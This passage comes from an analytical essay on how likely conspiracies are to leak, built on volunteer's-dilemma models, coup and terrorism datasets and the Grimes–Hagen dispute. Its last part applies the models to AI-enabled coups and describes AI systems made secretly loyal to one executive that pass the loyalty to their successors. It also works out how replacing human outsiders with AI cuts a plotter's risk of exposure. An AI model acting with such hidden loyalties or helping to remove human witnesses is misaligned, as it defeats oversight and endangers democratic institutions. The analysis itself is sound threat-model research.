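In the running example, suppose 2% of insiders are willing to leak and c is again half of b for them. In plots of up to 35 people, nobody waits and the independent model is exactly right, giving a 51% chance of a leak at 35 insiders. In larger plots, waiting keeps the chance at about 50%, so a plot with 100 insiders has a 50% chance of a leak instead of the 87% given by the independent model. If b is instead ten times c, insiders start waiting only when the plot has more than 114 members.

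Waiting therefore matters little in a small plot of loyalists, but much more if a plotter relies on people who would mostly like to see the plan fail, such as officials who dislike their orders but carry them out. Campos-Mercade calculates that one person alone is more likely to act than a group of N if γ exceeds 1 − (c/b)^(N/(N − 1)). In a group of ten with c at half of b, more than about 54% would have to be willing.

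### Experiments on waiting

The experiment closest to a leak is in *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019). One player divided a pot of money among the others, only some of whom knew its size. The outsiders, who didn't know, could reject an offer that looked unfair. If the pot was small, insiders gained by revealing its size, because the outsiders might otherwise reject a reasonable offer. If the pot was large, only concern for the outsiders could explain why an insider would speak up.

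About 60% of insiders revealed the size of the pot when nobody else could. When a second insider could also reveal it, the share fell to 20% for large pots, where the insiders had nothing to gain. If two insiders each independently speak up 20% of the time, the outsiders learn the truth 36% of the time, so adding the second insider makes a leak considerably less likely. The share didn't fall for small pots. People who leak for their own benefit may therefore wait less than people who leak on principle. This fits with the way suspects race to confess when the first to confess gets the best deal.

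Campos-Mercade tested whether willing people wait more when they know that others are willing. In a Hamburg laboratory, 378 subjects decided whether to pay €3 out of €10 so that a stranger would receive €5. One payment was enough, and either one, two or three people could make it. Campos-Mercade first identified the subjects who paid when they were alone, then told them how many of the six people in their new pool had done the same.

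The mostly willing pools had about five willing members each, and the other pools had one or two. Willing subjects paid about 85% of the time when alone, in either kind of pool. In groups of three, 60% of them paid if their pool had few willing members, but only 40% if it had many. As a result, the stranger did better with one person than with a group in the mostly willing pools, but better with a group in the others.

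He found a similar pattern in 80 earlier studies of bystanders. A person in need was more likely to get help from a lone bystander in 32 of them, and from a group in 48. He estimated that groups did better unless a lone bystander would help at least 80% of the time. That exception would rarely apply to conspiracies, because few plotters would take on a recruit who was 80% likely to report them.

Other experiments contradict Diekmann's prediction that large groups fail more often. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the game once each, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. At the lower cost, 31% volunteered in groups of three, close to the predicted 29%, but 21% volunteered in a group of 103, where the prediction was less than 1%.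 All sixteen groups of 15 or more, across both costs, had at least one volunteer, compared with only 67% of the groups of three at the lower cost and 41% at the higher one.

Goeree, Holt and Smith's *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (2017) also found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, but that larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer at all. They explain this by assuming that people choose with some random error, so a few volunteer even when the theory predicts they will wait. *Application*, a later reanalysis of their data, estimates that 67% of people volunteer in pairs and 20% in groups of twelve. At those rates, nobody volunteers in 11% of pairs and 7% of groups of twelve. Without random error, the theory predicts that this share rises from 6% of pairs to 22% of groups of twelve.

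Some people also prefer to be the one who acts. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave every member of a group except one a $10 bonus. Any of the others could give up $1 or $4 to help the unlucky member, and only the first to volunteer paid. Depending on the cost and on whether the group would learn who had helped, 15% to 36% of subjects were the kind who volunteered as soon as they could. Even at 15%, a group of ten would have an 80% chance of including at least one such person. Timing data also support this. In *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect*, Campos-Mercade reports that individuals in larger groups helped later and less often, but the person in need got help sooner.

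These results suggest that adding insiders usually makes a leak more likely, even though insiders wait for one another to act. But the volunteers in these experiments risked only a few euros or dollars, and nobody had selected the groups for loyalty, whereas a recruiter tries to keep out people like the eager 15%.

Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Whistleblowing Paradigms*, say there is still little research on how the number of bystanders affects whistleblowing. *Reporting Fraud* (2015), an experiment on managers' willingness to report fraud, found that when the evidence was strong, those who alone knew of the fraud were more willing to report it than those who knew that others were aware too. But Fischer and Gollwitzer warn that an intention to report differs from actual reporting and may have different causes.

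### When company makes leaking safer

The volunteer's dilemma assumes that an insider's cost of leaking is the same whether or not anyone else leaks. In practice, a second witness can make the first more believable and harder to punish. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) models a cost that falls steeply with each additional volunteer. If the cost of leaking alone is half the benefit of a leak, and each further leaker halves that cost again, the chance that ten insiders all stay silent falls from 46% to 23%. If the initial cost is low enough, larger groups become more likely to produce a leak than smaller ones. The paper mentions Psst, a nonprofit founded by a group of lawyers to help whistleblowers come forward together.

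In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a simple way to model people who follow one another. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before they will. He imagined a hundred people in a square, one with a threshold of zero, one with a threshold of one, and so on up to 99. The first person starts a riot, the second joins, and eventually all hundred take part. If the person with a threshold of one had a threshold of two instead, the riot would stop at a single person, even though the other 99 thresholds were the same.

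Only insiders with a threshold of zero can produce a first leak. If one leak exposes the plot, the number who would follow doesn't affect whether it is exposed. But counting followers as leakers can greatly inflate an estimate of q. Suppose that each of a hundred insiders has a 0.5% chance of leaking unprompted and that, after a first leak, each of the others has a 3.9% chance of following. Out of a hundred such plots, about 39 leak, with roughly 50 unprompted leakers and 150 followers. An analyst who counted all 200 leakers among the 10,000 insiders would put q at 2% and, assuming independence, expect 87 plots to leak. With the unprompted rate of 0.5%, the same model would correctly predict about 39.

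*Expecting* others to follow does change the chance of a first leak. Suppose an insider would gain 1 from leaking if someone backed up the story, but would lose 4 if nobody did. Leaking is then worthwhile only if the chance of support is above 80%. If all the insiders estimate that chance at 75%, they all stay silent. News that raised their estimates to 85% would give them all a reason to leak on the same day, even though their loyalty to the plot had not changed.

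Insiders can underestimate how much support they would have if they spoke out. The economist Timur Kuran argued that people who live under a feared government hide their real opinions, so opponents can't tell how numerous they are. When a few of them protest openly, others discover that they are not alone, and opposition that looked negligible can grow quickly. He applied this to the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe and cited a survey, taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which 76% of East Germans said the revolution had completely surprised them.

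The same could happen inside a plot. Ten insiders might all have doubts, yet each might stay silent, taking the others' show of loyalty as proof that nobody would back them up. Their silence would look like shared conviction to an outsider as well. But a plot can be more stable than a government in this respect, because everyone can see a protester in a square, while an insider who confides in the wrong colleague may only warn the leader.

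### Coups as coordination

The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that military coups are mostly coordination games. Few soldiers want to fight other soldiers, so most of them try to join whichever side they expect the rest to join. A coup can therefore succeed with a small force if its leaders convince everyone else that they have already won. This is why coup leaders usually try to seize the broadcasting station and announce that they are in control.

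On 20 July 1944 the plotters against Hitler failed to control German radio, which announced that he was alive while they were still sending out orders in the name of a new government. Many commanders who had begun to carry out the orders stopped. Major Otto Ernst Remer, whose battalion had sealed off the government quarter in Berlin, spoke to Hitler by telephone and then turned his troops against the plotters. In August 1991 the leaders of the Soviet coup controlled the television station, but its evening news showed Boris Yeltsin defying them from the top of a tank.

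Singh's account explains how an army can change sides within hours and loyalties can become almost perfectly correlated once events are public. It explains less about leaks during the preparations, when plotters still need secrecy and can't broadcast their strength. Insiders then have to guess that strength from rumors and from the few colleagues they know, so their guesses will differ more than those of soldiers listening to the same announcement. The risk of many defections at once should be greatest close to the day of action, when insiders learn who else is involved and whether the plan is likely to work.

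### When one leak is not enough

Hagen rejects the assumption, used so far, that a single leak exposes the plot. His best evidence comes from one of Grimes's own examples, surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the agency access to vast amounts of data. The press reported it and Congress took an interest, but little changed. Thomas Drake, who worked at the agency, tried official channels and then went to a newspaper reporter, and the government prosecuted him. Another NSA employee, William Binney, also spoke out, and officials pressed him hard to keep quiet. The program became an acknowledged fact only in 2013, after Edward Snowden supplied proof.

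Grimes dated the end of the NSA surveillance conspiracy to Snowden's leak. But his model assumes that any leak is enough to end a conspiracy, so this one should have ended seven years earlier, when Klein came forward.

These leakers influenced one another. Klein approached lawyers in January 2006, a few weeks after *The New York Times* revealed that the agency was wiretapping without warrants. Binney and several colleagues complained to the Pentagon's inspector general in 2002, and Drake helped investigate the complaint. Snowden has said that he learned from Drake's case and that there could have been no Snowden without a Drake. Drake's experience gave insiders a reason to distrust official channels and to bring documents. It may also have frightened other employees into silence, but there is no way to count them.

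Hagen gives other examples of leaks that failed at first. Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded in 1972. A group of Black professionals, including an employee of the Public Health Service, had earlier written to *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* about it without result. Frederic Whitehurst, who reported the misuse of forensic evidence at the FBI, lost his job and waited ten years for vindication.

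Outsiders have good reason to be cautious about confessions, because some are false. Hagen also mentions Loyd Jowers, who said he played a small part in a plot to kill Martin Luther King. A civil jury believed him, but the Justice Department investigated and concluded in 2000 that his story was not credible.

Ross counts a conspiracy as exposed only once a reputable news source has affirmed it, but stopping a plot may not require public acceptance. A coup can fail without any publicity if one official believes an insider and has the power to arrest the leaders. On the other hand, a coup needs secrecy only until it succeeds, so a leak that takes years to convince people comes too late to stop it.

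If outsiders need several accounts, correlation can hurt the plotters. The table shows the chance of getting enough leaks from a hundred insiders who each have a 2% chance of leaking. The last two columns use the beta model and the two-type model (C and D in the earlier comparison), both with a correlation of 0.1.

| Leaks needed | Independent insiders | Beta model | Two-type model |
|---|---|---|---|
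| 1 | 87% | 37% | 17% |
| 2 | 60% | 26% | 17% |
| 3 | 32% | 21% | 17% |
| 5 | 5% | 14% | 17% |

Independent insiders produce two leaks on average and rarely as many as five. In the two-type model, most plots never leak, but a leaky one has about twelve leakers, so it is almost as likely to reach five leaks as one. This kind of correlation helps the plotters if three leaks or fewer are enough for exposure, and hurts them if it takes four or more. But if the insiders all share a single decision one time in ten and otherwise act independently, the chance of reaching five leaks stays at about 5%.

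Followers don't affect whether a first leak happens, but they make several leaks much more likely. In the example with a 0.5% chance of leaking unprompted, fewer than 0.02% of plots would produce five leaks if nobody followed, compared with about 23% with followers.

Small plots benefit most when outsiders demand corroboration. With ten insiders, the chance of at least two leaks is 1.6% under independence and 5.7% in the two-type model, and five leaks are practically impossible in either. The demand may also discourage a first leak, since an insider who thinks four others would have to follow has little reason to take the risk. Bergstrom and colleagues similarly conclude that eager volunteers can overcome free-riding unless a task needs many people to take part.

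Correlated leakers may also be less convincing. Five people who reached the same conclusion separately provide better evidence than five friends who compared notes or share a grievance against their employer. The table treats every leak as equally persuasive, so it probably overstates how much correlation hurts the plotters.

Documents can make a single leak decisive. Snowden's were so specific that the director of national intelligence confirmed the programs' existence within days. Hagen points out that in Watergate an informant's revelations might not have been enough without President Nixon's tapes. The documents have to prove the allegation itself, though. Klein's showed how AT&T had wired a secret room in San Francisco, but not what the agency did with the data.

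Suppose outsiders will believe either one leaker with proof or five without it. If no leaker has proof, a hundred independent insiders have a 5% chance of exposing the plot. If each leaker has a 7% chance of having proof, this rises to 17%, the same as in the two-type model. Proof makes almost no difference in that model because a leaky plot nearly always produces five leakers. If the chance of having proof is above 7%, correlation protects the plotters again. At 10%, independent insiders would expose 21% of plots, compared with 17% in the two-type model.

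## What the record of real plots says about the size of the correlation

To measure the correlation instead of assuming it is 0.1, a researcher would need records of many plots, including how many insiders each had and whether any of them leaked. The best-known estimates of leak rates come from only three plots.

### Three plots, three observations

Grimes counts 30,000 insiders in PRISM, 6,700 in the Tuskegee study and 500 in the FBI laboratory, or 37,200 in total. If the insiders in a plot share the same Q, all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency provide a single observation of it, and the sample size is three. A sample that small reveals little about how much Q varies between plots.

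Much of the sixty-fold gap between the FBI estimate and the other two comes from how Grimes calculated them, though some plots may also be much better at keeping secrets than others. He assumed that each secret had an even chance of leaking by the time it came out. A secret that lasted six years therefore has about a 12% chance of leaking each year, and p is roughly that figure divided by the number of insiders. By his count, PRISM and the FBI case both lasted six years, but PRISM had 30,000 insiders and the FBI case had 500, which accounts for the sixty-fold difference between them.

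Those headcounts depended partly on whom Grimes chose to count. The FBI scandal centered on 28 hair analysts, at least 26 of whom had given misleading testimony, but Grimes counted the whole forensic staff because Frederic Whitehurst had exposed wider problems. With 28 insiders, p would have been about 0.44%, more than a thousand times the PRISM figure. If only 500 people at the NSA had known about PRISM, the PRISM estimate would have matched his estimate for the whole FBI forensic staff. For Tuskegee, Grimes couldn't find historical staff numbers, so he used the present-day officer corps of the entire Public Health Service, although the study belonged to its much smaller venereal disease division.

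Chance could also explain some of the spread. Counting each insider's years of silence separately, PRISM lasted 180,000 person-years before the first leak, Tuskegee 167,500 and the FBI case 3,000. Even if all insiders acted independently and had the same p, the longest of three plots would last at least sixty times as many person-years as the shortest about 7% of the time. So even with perfect headcounts, the three cases would be weak evidence that p varies between plots.

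### Disputes over the three cases

The philosopher Dentith, in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, objects that none of the three leakers was a conspirator. Whitehurst reported fraud he had taken no part in, Edward Snowden discovered a program that others had set up, and Peter Buxtun learned of the Tuskegee study through his job at the Public Health Service. Hagen partly defends Grimes, because all three worked inside the institutions involved and were better placed than the public to find out.

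All three still knew enough to count as insiders. If knowledge makes someone an insider, though, N should include everyone who knew and no one else. Dentith points out that many NSA employees may not have known that the data they processed had been obtained illegally. Hagen thinks N should be the number of people in a position to find out, but considers that number impossible to measure. The cases are also a problem for anyone studying correlation, because nobody had picked these leakers for their loyalty to the secret. They are better evidence about employees who come across wrongdoing than about chosen plotters.

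Hagen suggests that a faked Moon landing might have needed only a few hundred people who knew the truth. With 300 insiders instead of 411,000, Grimes's formula gives a 95% chance of exposure after about 2,440 years instead of 3.7. This comparison isn't quite fair, because it corrects the headcount for the Moon landing but keeps a p that comes from a similar overcount. If only 1% of the NSA's staff (300 people) knew about PRISM, p would be a hundred times higher, and the chance of exposure for a 300-person Moon hoax would reach 95% in 26 years. The result depends on what share of each workforce knew, which is unknown.

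The length of the Tuskegee study is also in dispute. Grimes counts 25 years, from 1947, because he considers the study unethical only once doctors withheld penicillin. Hagen replies that doctors had deceived the men about their disease since 1932, and that the question is how long people kept the secret, whether or not it was unethical. Using 40 years lowers p to 2.6 × 10^−6, below the PRISM figure. Grimes would then have taken his lowest estimate from Tuskegee, which would have raised his limit for a ten-year conspiracy from 1,257 people to about 1,970.

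A secret kept by 6,700 people for 40 years is not enough on its own to refute the analysis, contrary to another of Hagen's claims. Grimes's formula, with the PRISM value of p, gives such a secret a 34% chance of lasting that long.

Tuskegee was an odd secret, since the researchers published their results in medical journals. Hagen notes that many of those involved apparently still believed the study was justified. If so, their silence had a common cause, which was that none of them saw anything to report.

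### The plots that nobody discovered

Ross argues that no sample of exposed conspiracies can provide p for unexposed ones, because the plots that stay hidden may punish leakers more harshly or choose their members more carefully. Taking the lowest of three estimates helps only if PRISM was about as discreet as a large conspiracy can be, which Ross sees no reason to believe. Experiments are hardly an alternative, because they would need dishonest subjects who feel little guilt and penalties for talking that could ruin a life, which no ethics board would approve.

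Grimes accepts that relying on exposed cases might make p too high, but argues that his other choices favor the conspirators so heavily that the true p is probably higher than his estimate. He adds that even fairly small conspiracies such as Watergate came out quickly, but Watergate is also an exposed case, so it has the same problem. His overcounting may well have lowered p a hundredfold, but the number of undiscovered plots has no known limit, so we can't tell which error is larger.

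Leaving silent plots out of the sample also hides correlation. If the two-type model were true, a researcher who studied only exposed plots of a hundred people would estimate q at 11.8%, the rate within leaky plots, instead of the true average of 2%. The insiders in that sample would also look independent, because they would all have the same chance of leaking.

A researcher could partly avoid this by starting from archives that open on a fixed date or after a government falls. These can reveal secrets that nobody leaked, though only if somebody wrote them down.

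### A test based on size

Even without knowing how any insider makes decisions, a researcher could test independence by comparing plots of different sizes. Under independence the chance that everyone stays silent is (1 − q)^N, so

−ln(chance of silence) = N × −ln(1 − q)

A plot with ten times as many insiders therefore has ten times the value on the left. If insiders share a Q that varies between plots, the value grows more slowly, because a new recruit to a group that has kept quiet so far is less likely to leak. The table shows this growth in the beta model with an average q of 2%.

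| Correlation | Leak among 10 insiders | Leak among 100 insiders | Growth of −ln(chance of silence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 87% | 10-fold |
| 0.01 | 18% | 75% | 7.2-fold |
| 0.1 | 13% | 37% | 3.3-fold |
| 0.3 | 8% | 17% | 2.2-fold |
| 0.5 | 6% | 10% | 1.8-fold |

If the correlation were 0.1 and the beta model were right, a complete record of a hundred plots of each size would usually be enough to reject independence. Measuring the correlation would be harder, because the growth also depends on how the insiders' decisions are linked. At a correlation of 0.1, the growth is 1.4-fold in the two-type model and 8.4-fold if all the insiders share one decision a tenth of the time.

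A complete record is unlikely, and an incomplete one can make independent insiders look correlated. Suppose insiders act independently, each with a 2% chance of leaking (q), and the record includes every leaky plot but only one in five silent ones. Leaky plots would make up 53% of recorded plots with ten insiders and 97% with a hundred. The negative logarithm of the silent share would then grow 4.7-fold instead of tenfold, and a researcher would find a correlation that didn't exist.

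Small and large plots also differ in ways that can affect q. If recruiters become less careful as a group grows, q rises with size, which can hide a real correlation. If insiders in larger groups wait for someone else to act, or if only leaders with unusual control can assemble a hundred people, q falls with size, which looks like correlation even if there is none.

Another problem is that researchers usually know a plot's size only at the moment it ended. A plot that would have grown to a hundred people but leaked at the twelfth recruit is recorded as a plot of twelve that leaked. This makes small plots look leakier than they are and large ones look safer, which again resembles correlation.

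### Records of coups

Coups avoid part of Ross's objection, because a coup becomes public once soldiers launch it, whether or not anyone leaked the plot beforehand. The largest list, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois, contains 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026. Of these, 472 were successful coups, 408 were failed attempts and 281 were conspiracies stopped before the plotters could act.

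Stopped conspiracies make up 24% of the total, but this isn't the share of plots that leaked. Some governments invent plots to justify arrests, and some real plotters give up without anyone finding out. A failed attempt may also have leaked in part. The July 1944 plot would count as an attempt even though informers had already got some of its members arrested.

The list is still changing. It grew by 180 events between the 2023 and 2026 versions. According to the Cline Center's notes, 113 of these came from rechecking other researchers' lists, including 66 events that another team had discarded. The center has also reclassified a December 2022 event in Brazil from an attempt to a conspiracy.

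The main gap in the data for the size test is the number of plotters. *Cline Center Coup d'État Project Dataset* (Peyton, Bajjalieh and colleagues, 2023) records details such as whether the coup was military and whether the deposed leader fled, but not how many people took part. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) covers 474 coups and distinguishes civilian leaders from junior, mid-ranking and senior officers. A leader's rank is useful for studying what happens after a coup, but it is a poor substitute for the number of plotters.

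A headcount might not be enough either. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) models plotters who move as soon as their chance of success justifies the risk of hanging. The success rate of coups then reflects how much risk plotters will accept, which would explain why it stays near one-half (54% for the coups and attempts on the Cline Center's list). In this model, success depends on arms, command and closeness to the ruler, and extra people add nothing by themselves. If that is right, a large plot may be a sign that its leaders lacked allies in the right posts, so it would differ from a small one in more than size. The argument is theoretical, but it is a good reason not to treat the size of a coup plot as random.

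### Records of terrorist plots

Terrorist plots in the United States have succeeded more often when they had more participants, which is the opposite of what the independent model predicts. START's *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016), a brief from a research consortium based at the University of Maryland, covers 475 plots for which the number of participants is known. Attackers succeeded at least partly in 50% of plots by one person, 61% of plots by two or three, and 73% of plots by four or more.

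Positive correlation can't produce this pattern by itself, since a group is never less likely to leak than a single person with the same q. Larger groups must have had some other advantage, or the records must be misleading.

START suggests that a group can divide up the preparations so that each member does less to attract attention, but describes this as largely conjecture. Visible preparation does seem to make a plot more likely to fail. Attackers succeeded in 68% of plots with two or fewer known preparatory acts, but in only 23.5% of those with more than ten.

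The comparison also has several weaknesses as evidence about leaks. Each planned attack counts separately, so a cell that carries out a series of arsons may add several successes to the total for large groups. Police may stop a plot before its members have finished recruiting. And the unsuccessful plots include some in which a device failed or the plotters called off the attack.

The figures at least put an upper limit on how often these groups leaked. Even if insiders caused every failure among groups of four or more, only 27% of those groups' recorded plots leaked. For four independent people, that would mean a q of about 7.5%, and the true figure must be lower because many failures had other causes.

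A smaller British study, *Differences between lone, pair and group terror attackers analysed in study* (Jacques, 2024), found a similar pattern. Among attackers convicted in England and Wales, 30% of those who acted alone completed their plans, compared with 40% of those in pairs and 41% of those in larger groups. The sample has only 44 lone attackers, 20 people in pairs and 79 in larger groups, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The study also counts people instead of plots, so a plot with ten convicted members counts ten times.

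In both countries, most failed plots fail without an insider leaking them. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) examined 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets over 25 years and concluded that authorities stopped most of them through ordinary police work and domestic intelligence. Some of that intelligence may have come from insiders, but an undercover officer who joins a plot isn't leaking it in the way that a member who changes his mind is.

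START (2017) separates plots that failed because of the plotters' own mistakes or second thoughts from those that others foiled. The same project, which CISAC's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* also describes, covers 121 plots in the United States and 314 in allied countries between 1993 and 2017. But its "foiled" category includes tips from friends, relatives and the public as well as police operations, so anyone using it to estimate q would first have to divide it further.

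Newer work focuses on plots missing from the records. Hegghammer and Ketchley (2025) call the loss of plots before they become attacks "plot attrition". Using data on jihadism in Europe, they find that common research designs can give different results depending on whether they count plots or attacks. Plot counts can also miss cases. The University of Oslo's *Foiled plots* describes a European list that includes a foiled plot only if there is good evidence of a target and of material steps, such as bombs, guns or maps. This rule sensibly keeps out dubious cases, but it also leaves out any plot that an insider reported after the first meeting.

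In *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, Kaplan (2012) uses prosecution records to estimate how many plots were under way at a given time. If new plots begin at a steady rate, the average number in progress is that rate multiplied by the average duration. This method can account for plots that the police haven't discovered yet, but not for a kind of plot that never ends in an arrest or an attack.

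### How much remains open

None of these datasets records both how many people knew of each plot and whether any of them talked, so none is enough to determine the size of the correlation.

The known leaks make a very high correlation unlikely in large institutions. If q is 2% and the correlation is 0.5, then when one insider leaks, each of the others has a 51% chance of leaking too. Whitehurst sent his superiors several hundred letters between 1992 and 1997, and far fewer than half of the laboratory's staff joined him. But a few friends who have vetted one another could be much more alike than the staff of a government laboratory, and there is no comparable evidence about them.

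For a plot of that kind, any correlation from 0 to about 0.5 is compatible with the evidence, though the upper figure is a judgment rather than a measurement. In the beta model with a q of 2%, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 lowers the chance of a leak from 87% to 10% for a hundred insiders, and from 18% to 6% for ten.

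## How much risk each recruit adds to an AI-enabled power grab

AI did not do most of the work in any recorded plot. Anyone estimating the risk of a leak from a plot in which it does has to start with the people AI would replace and how likely they would have been to reveal the plot.

### Why coups have needed so many people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, an AI strategy institute, point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and a wider workforce. They argue that coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

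Davidson and his coauthors consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots in place of soldiers. The simplest danger they describe is AI that openly obeys one leader. A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow his orders, and the army might rush to deploy them without deciding what they should do if an order is illegal. An AI company might replace its senior engineers with systems that follow any lawful instruction, including some that would help with a coup later.

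AI systems could also have secret loyalties. A chief executive whose engineers are AI systems could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and an army might eventually buy those successors. In 2025 Davidson and his coauthors thought this would be very difficult to do unnoticed, because inserting a loyalty still took people a lot of technical work. They expected it to become much easier once AI did that work.

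A few people might have the best AI to themselves. They could use it to develop weapons or hack into an army's robots, without needing workers who might blow the whistle. A few battalions might be enough to seize power, as in past coups.

Recent events have made this last danger less remote. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People inside and outside the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Their concern is safety, and the article doesn't suggest that anyone is seeking power. But such a policy would leave fewer people with access to the strongest systems.

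Replacing soldiers with AI doesn't necessarily prevent many leaks. Most soldiers in a coup learn of it on the day, when someone orders them to seize a building or stay in barracks. They can refuse, but they had no earlier chance to leak the plan. The officers, planners and technicians who prepare a coup may know about it for months, so an AI system that takes over their work removes people who could have leaked the plan as well as refused to take part.

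### Twenty loyalists and thirty outsiders

Suppose a coup needs fifty insiders and any leak exposes it. Twenty of them are loyalists from one faction who follow the two-type model, in which 83% of such groups never leak and, in the other 17%, each member has an 11.8% chance of leaking. The average loyalist has a 2% chance of leaking, and the chance that at least one of the twenty leaks is about 16%.

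If the other thirty members come from the same faction, the chance of exposure rises only to about 17%. Some groups never leak, even with thirty more members of the same kind, and in the groups that do, the first twenty members would already have exposed the plot 92% of the time.

Now suppose that the other thirty are outsiders, each with the same 2% chance of leaking but acting independently of the core and of one another. The core has an 84.4% chance of staying silent, and all thirty outsiders have a 54.5% chance (0.98^30). The chance that everyone stays silent is therefore 46%, and the chance of exposure is about 54%. The first outsider adds 1.7 percentage points of risk, more than the 1.3 points that thirty extra loyalists add combined.

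The table shows how much this depends on how the loyalists are correlated. Everyone's average chance of leaking is 2%, and the correlation between two loyalists is 0.1 in the first two columns of figures.

| Insiders | Loyalists follow the two-type model | Loyalists follow the beta model | Loyalists are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 loyalists | 16% | 20% | 33% |
| 50 loyalists | 17% | 29% | 64% |
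| 20 loyalists and 30 outsiders | 54% | 56% | 64% |

In both correlated models, adding thirty outsiders exposes the plot far more often than adding thirty more loyalists. If the loyalists are independent, both groups add the same risk.

AI therefore reduces a plotter's risk of exposure most when it replaces outsiders. In the two-type model, the chance of exposure falls from 54% to 31% if AI does the work of twenty of the thirty outsiders, but only to 45% if it does the work of the twenty loyalists. An estimator who knows only that AI has cut a plot from fifty people to thirty can't tell which figure applies.

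The outsiders' 2% is probably too low, because nobody has picked them for loyalty. At 5% each, the fifty-person plot would have an 82% chance of exposure. But the outsiders may not be independent of one another. If all thirty came from a second faction that was just as closely correlated and had no ties to the first, the chance of exposure would be about 30%.

### When loyal recruits run out

Under independence with a constant q, each recruit adds less risk than the one before. This stops being true when a plotter runs out of loyal people and starts recruiting outsiders. In the example, the first loyalist adds 2 points to the chance of exposure and the twentieth adds 0.18. The first outsider adds 1.7 points, about nine times as much as the twentieth loyalist. Even the thirtieth outsider adds 0.9.

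A gradual decline in loyalty can have the same effect. Let q₁ be one recruit's chance of leaking and q₂ the next recruit's. If all insiders act independently, the second adds more risk than the first whenever

q₂ > q₁/(1 − q₁)

If the first recruit has a 2% chance of leaking, the second adds more risk than the first if their own chance is above 2.04%. Suppose a plotter recruits their most reliable friend first, who has a 0.5% chance of leaking, and each further recruit is 5% more likely to leak than the one before. The first recruit adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of exposure, and the twentieth adds 1.1. The added risk keeps rising until about the 48th recruit, whose own chance of leaking is about 5%. A plot with fifty such recruits has a 65% chance of exposure. If AI does the work of the last thirty, that chance falls to 15%, but if it does the work of the first thirty, the chance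 falls only to 52%.

No one knows how many loyal recruits a real plotter could find. AI could also give loyal amateurs the expertise they lack, so that a plotter would not have to rely on specialists of doubtful loyalty. The total number of loyalists in an organization would then be a better guide to the danger than the number with the right training.

The next table covers the earlier plot, which has fifty jobs and only twenty loyalists to fill them. We assume that AI replaces the outsiders first and, for now, that the AI systems never leak.

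| Jobs done by AI | People left | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 loyalists, 30 outsiders | 54% |
| 10 | 20 loyalists, 20 outsiders | 44% |
| 20 | 20 loyalists, 10 outsiders | 31% |
| 30 | 20 loyalists | 16% |
| 40 | 10 loyalists | 12% |
| 49 | 1 person | 2% |

Replacing the thirty outsiders lowers the chance of exposure by 38 points, and replacing the next ten people lowers it by only another 3 or 4. Replacing the last nine lowers it by more than that, because correlated loyalty only partly protects a group of ten, and a person acting alone has no accomplices who might leak. So the claim that shrinking a faction does little to reduce the risk of exposure applies only to groups that stay above about ten.

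These figures leave out people who refuse to join. A plot that approaches fewer people also has fewer refusers, so the real drop in risk would be larger.

### How alike the staff of an AI company are

Forethought expects the leaders of AI projects to be among the people best placed to attempt an AI-enabled coup, and their employees would be well placed to notice. Thirty of those employees might behave like thirty outsiders or like thirty more loyalists, depending on how much their interests and beliefs overlap. The available evidence comes from ordinary disputes at work, so it provides some information about shared incentives but none about whether anyone at these companies is plotting.

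OpenAI's staff acted together in November 2023, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees sided with him against the board responsible for overseeing him. They signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him, and he returned that week.

Loyalty to Altman was only one possible reason to sign. The crisis also threatened the company and a planned sale of employees' shares that valued it at about $86 billion. Later signers knew that most of their colleagues had already signed. We can't tell from a single letter signed by 95% of employees whether their willingness to sign was highly correlated or just high on average, and signing a public letter is very different from helping to hide a crime. But the letter does show that one event can give nearly everyone in such a company the same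 reason to act.

Employees who own stock in their company have a common interest in its value. In May 2024 reporters revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticize the company. Sam Altman, its chief executive, replied that OpenAI had never taken back such shares and that the clause embarrassed him, and the company released former employees from the promise. But while employees believed the threat, it gave many of them the same reason to keep quiet.

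It's less clear how shares would affect employees who discovered a plan to seize power. Exposing the plan could wipe out much of their wealth, but so could a failed attempt, and fear of that failure might persuade many of them to stop the plan early. Employees who can sell their shares on a stock exchange have less at stake either way. Anthropic has gone public, so its employees' wealth should depend less on the company's future as they sell.

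Some employees do speak out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions a 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies signed. The four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which suggests people willing to speak may still be afraid to do so openly.

More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills in 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' strongest models could be released safely. Several feared that executives would put profits first. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

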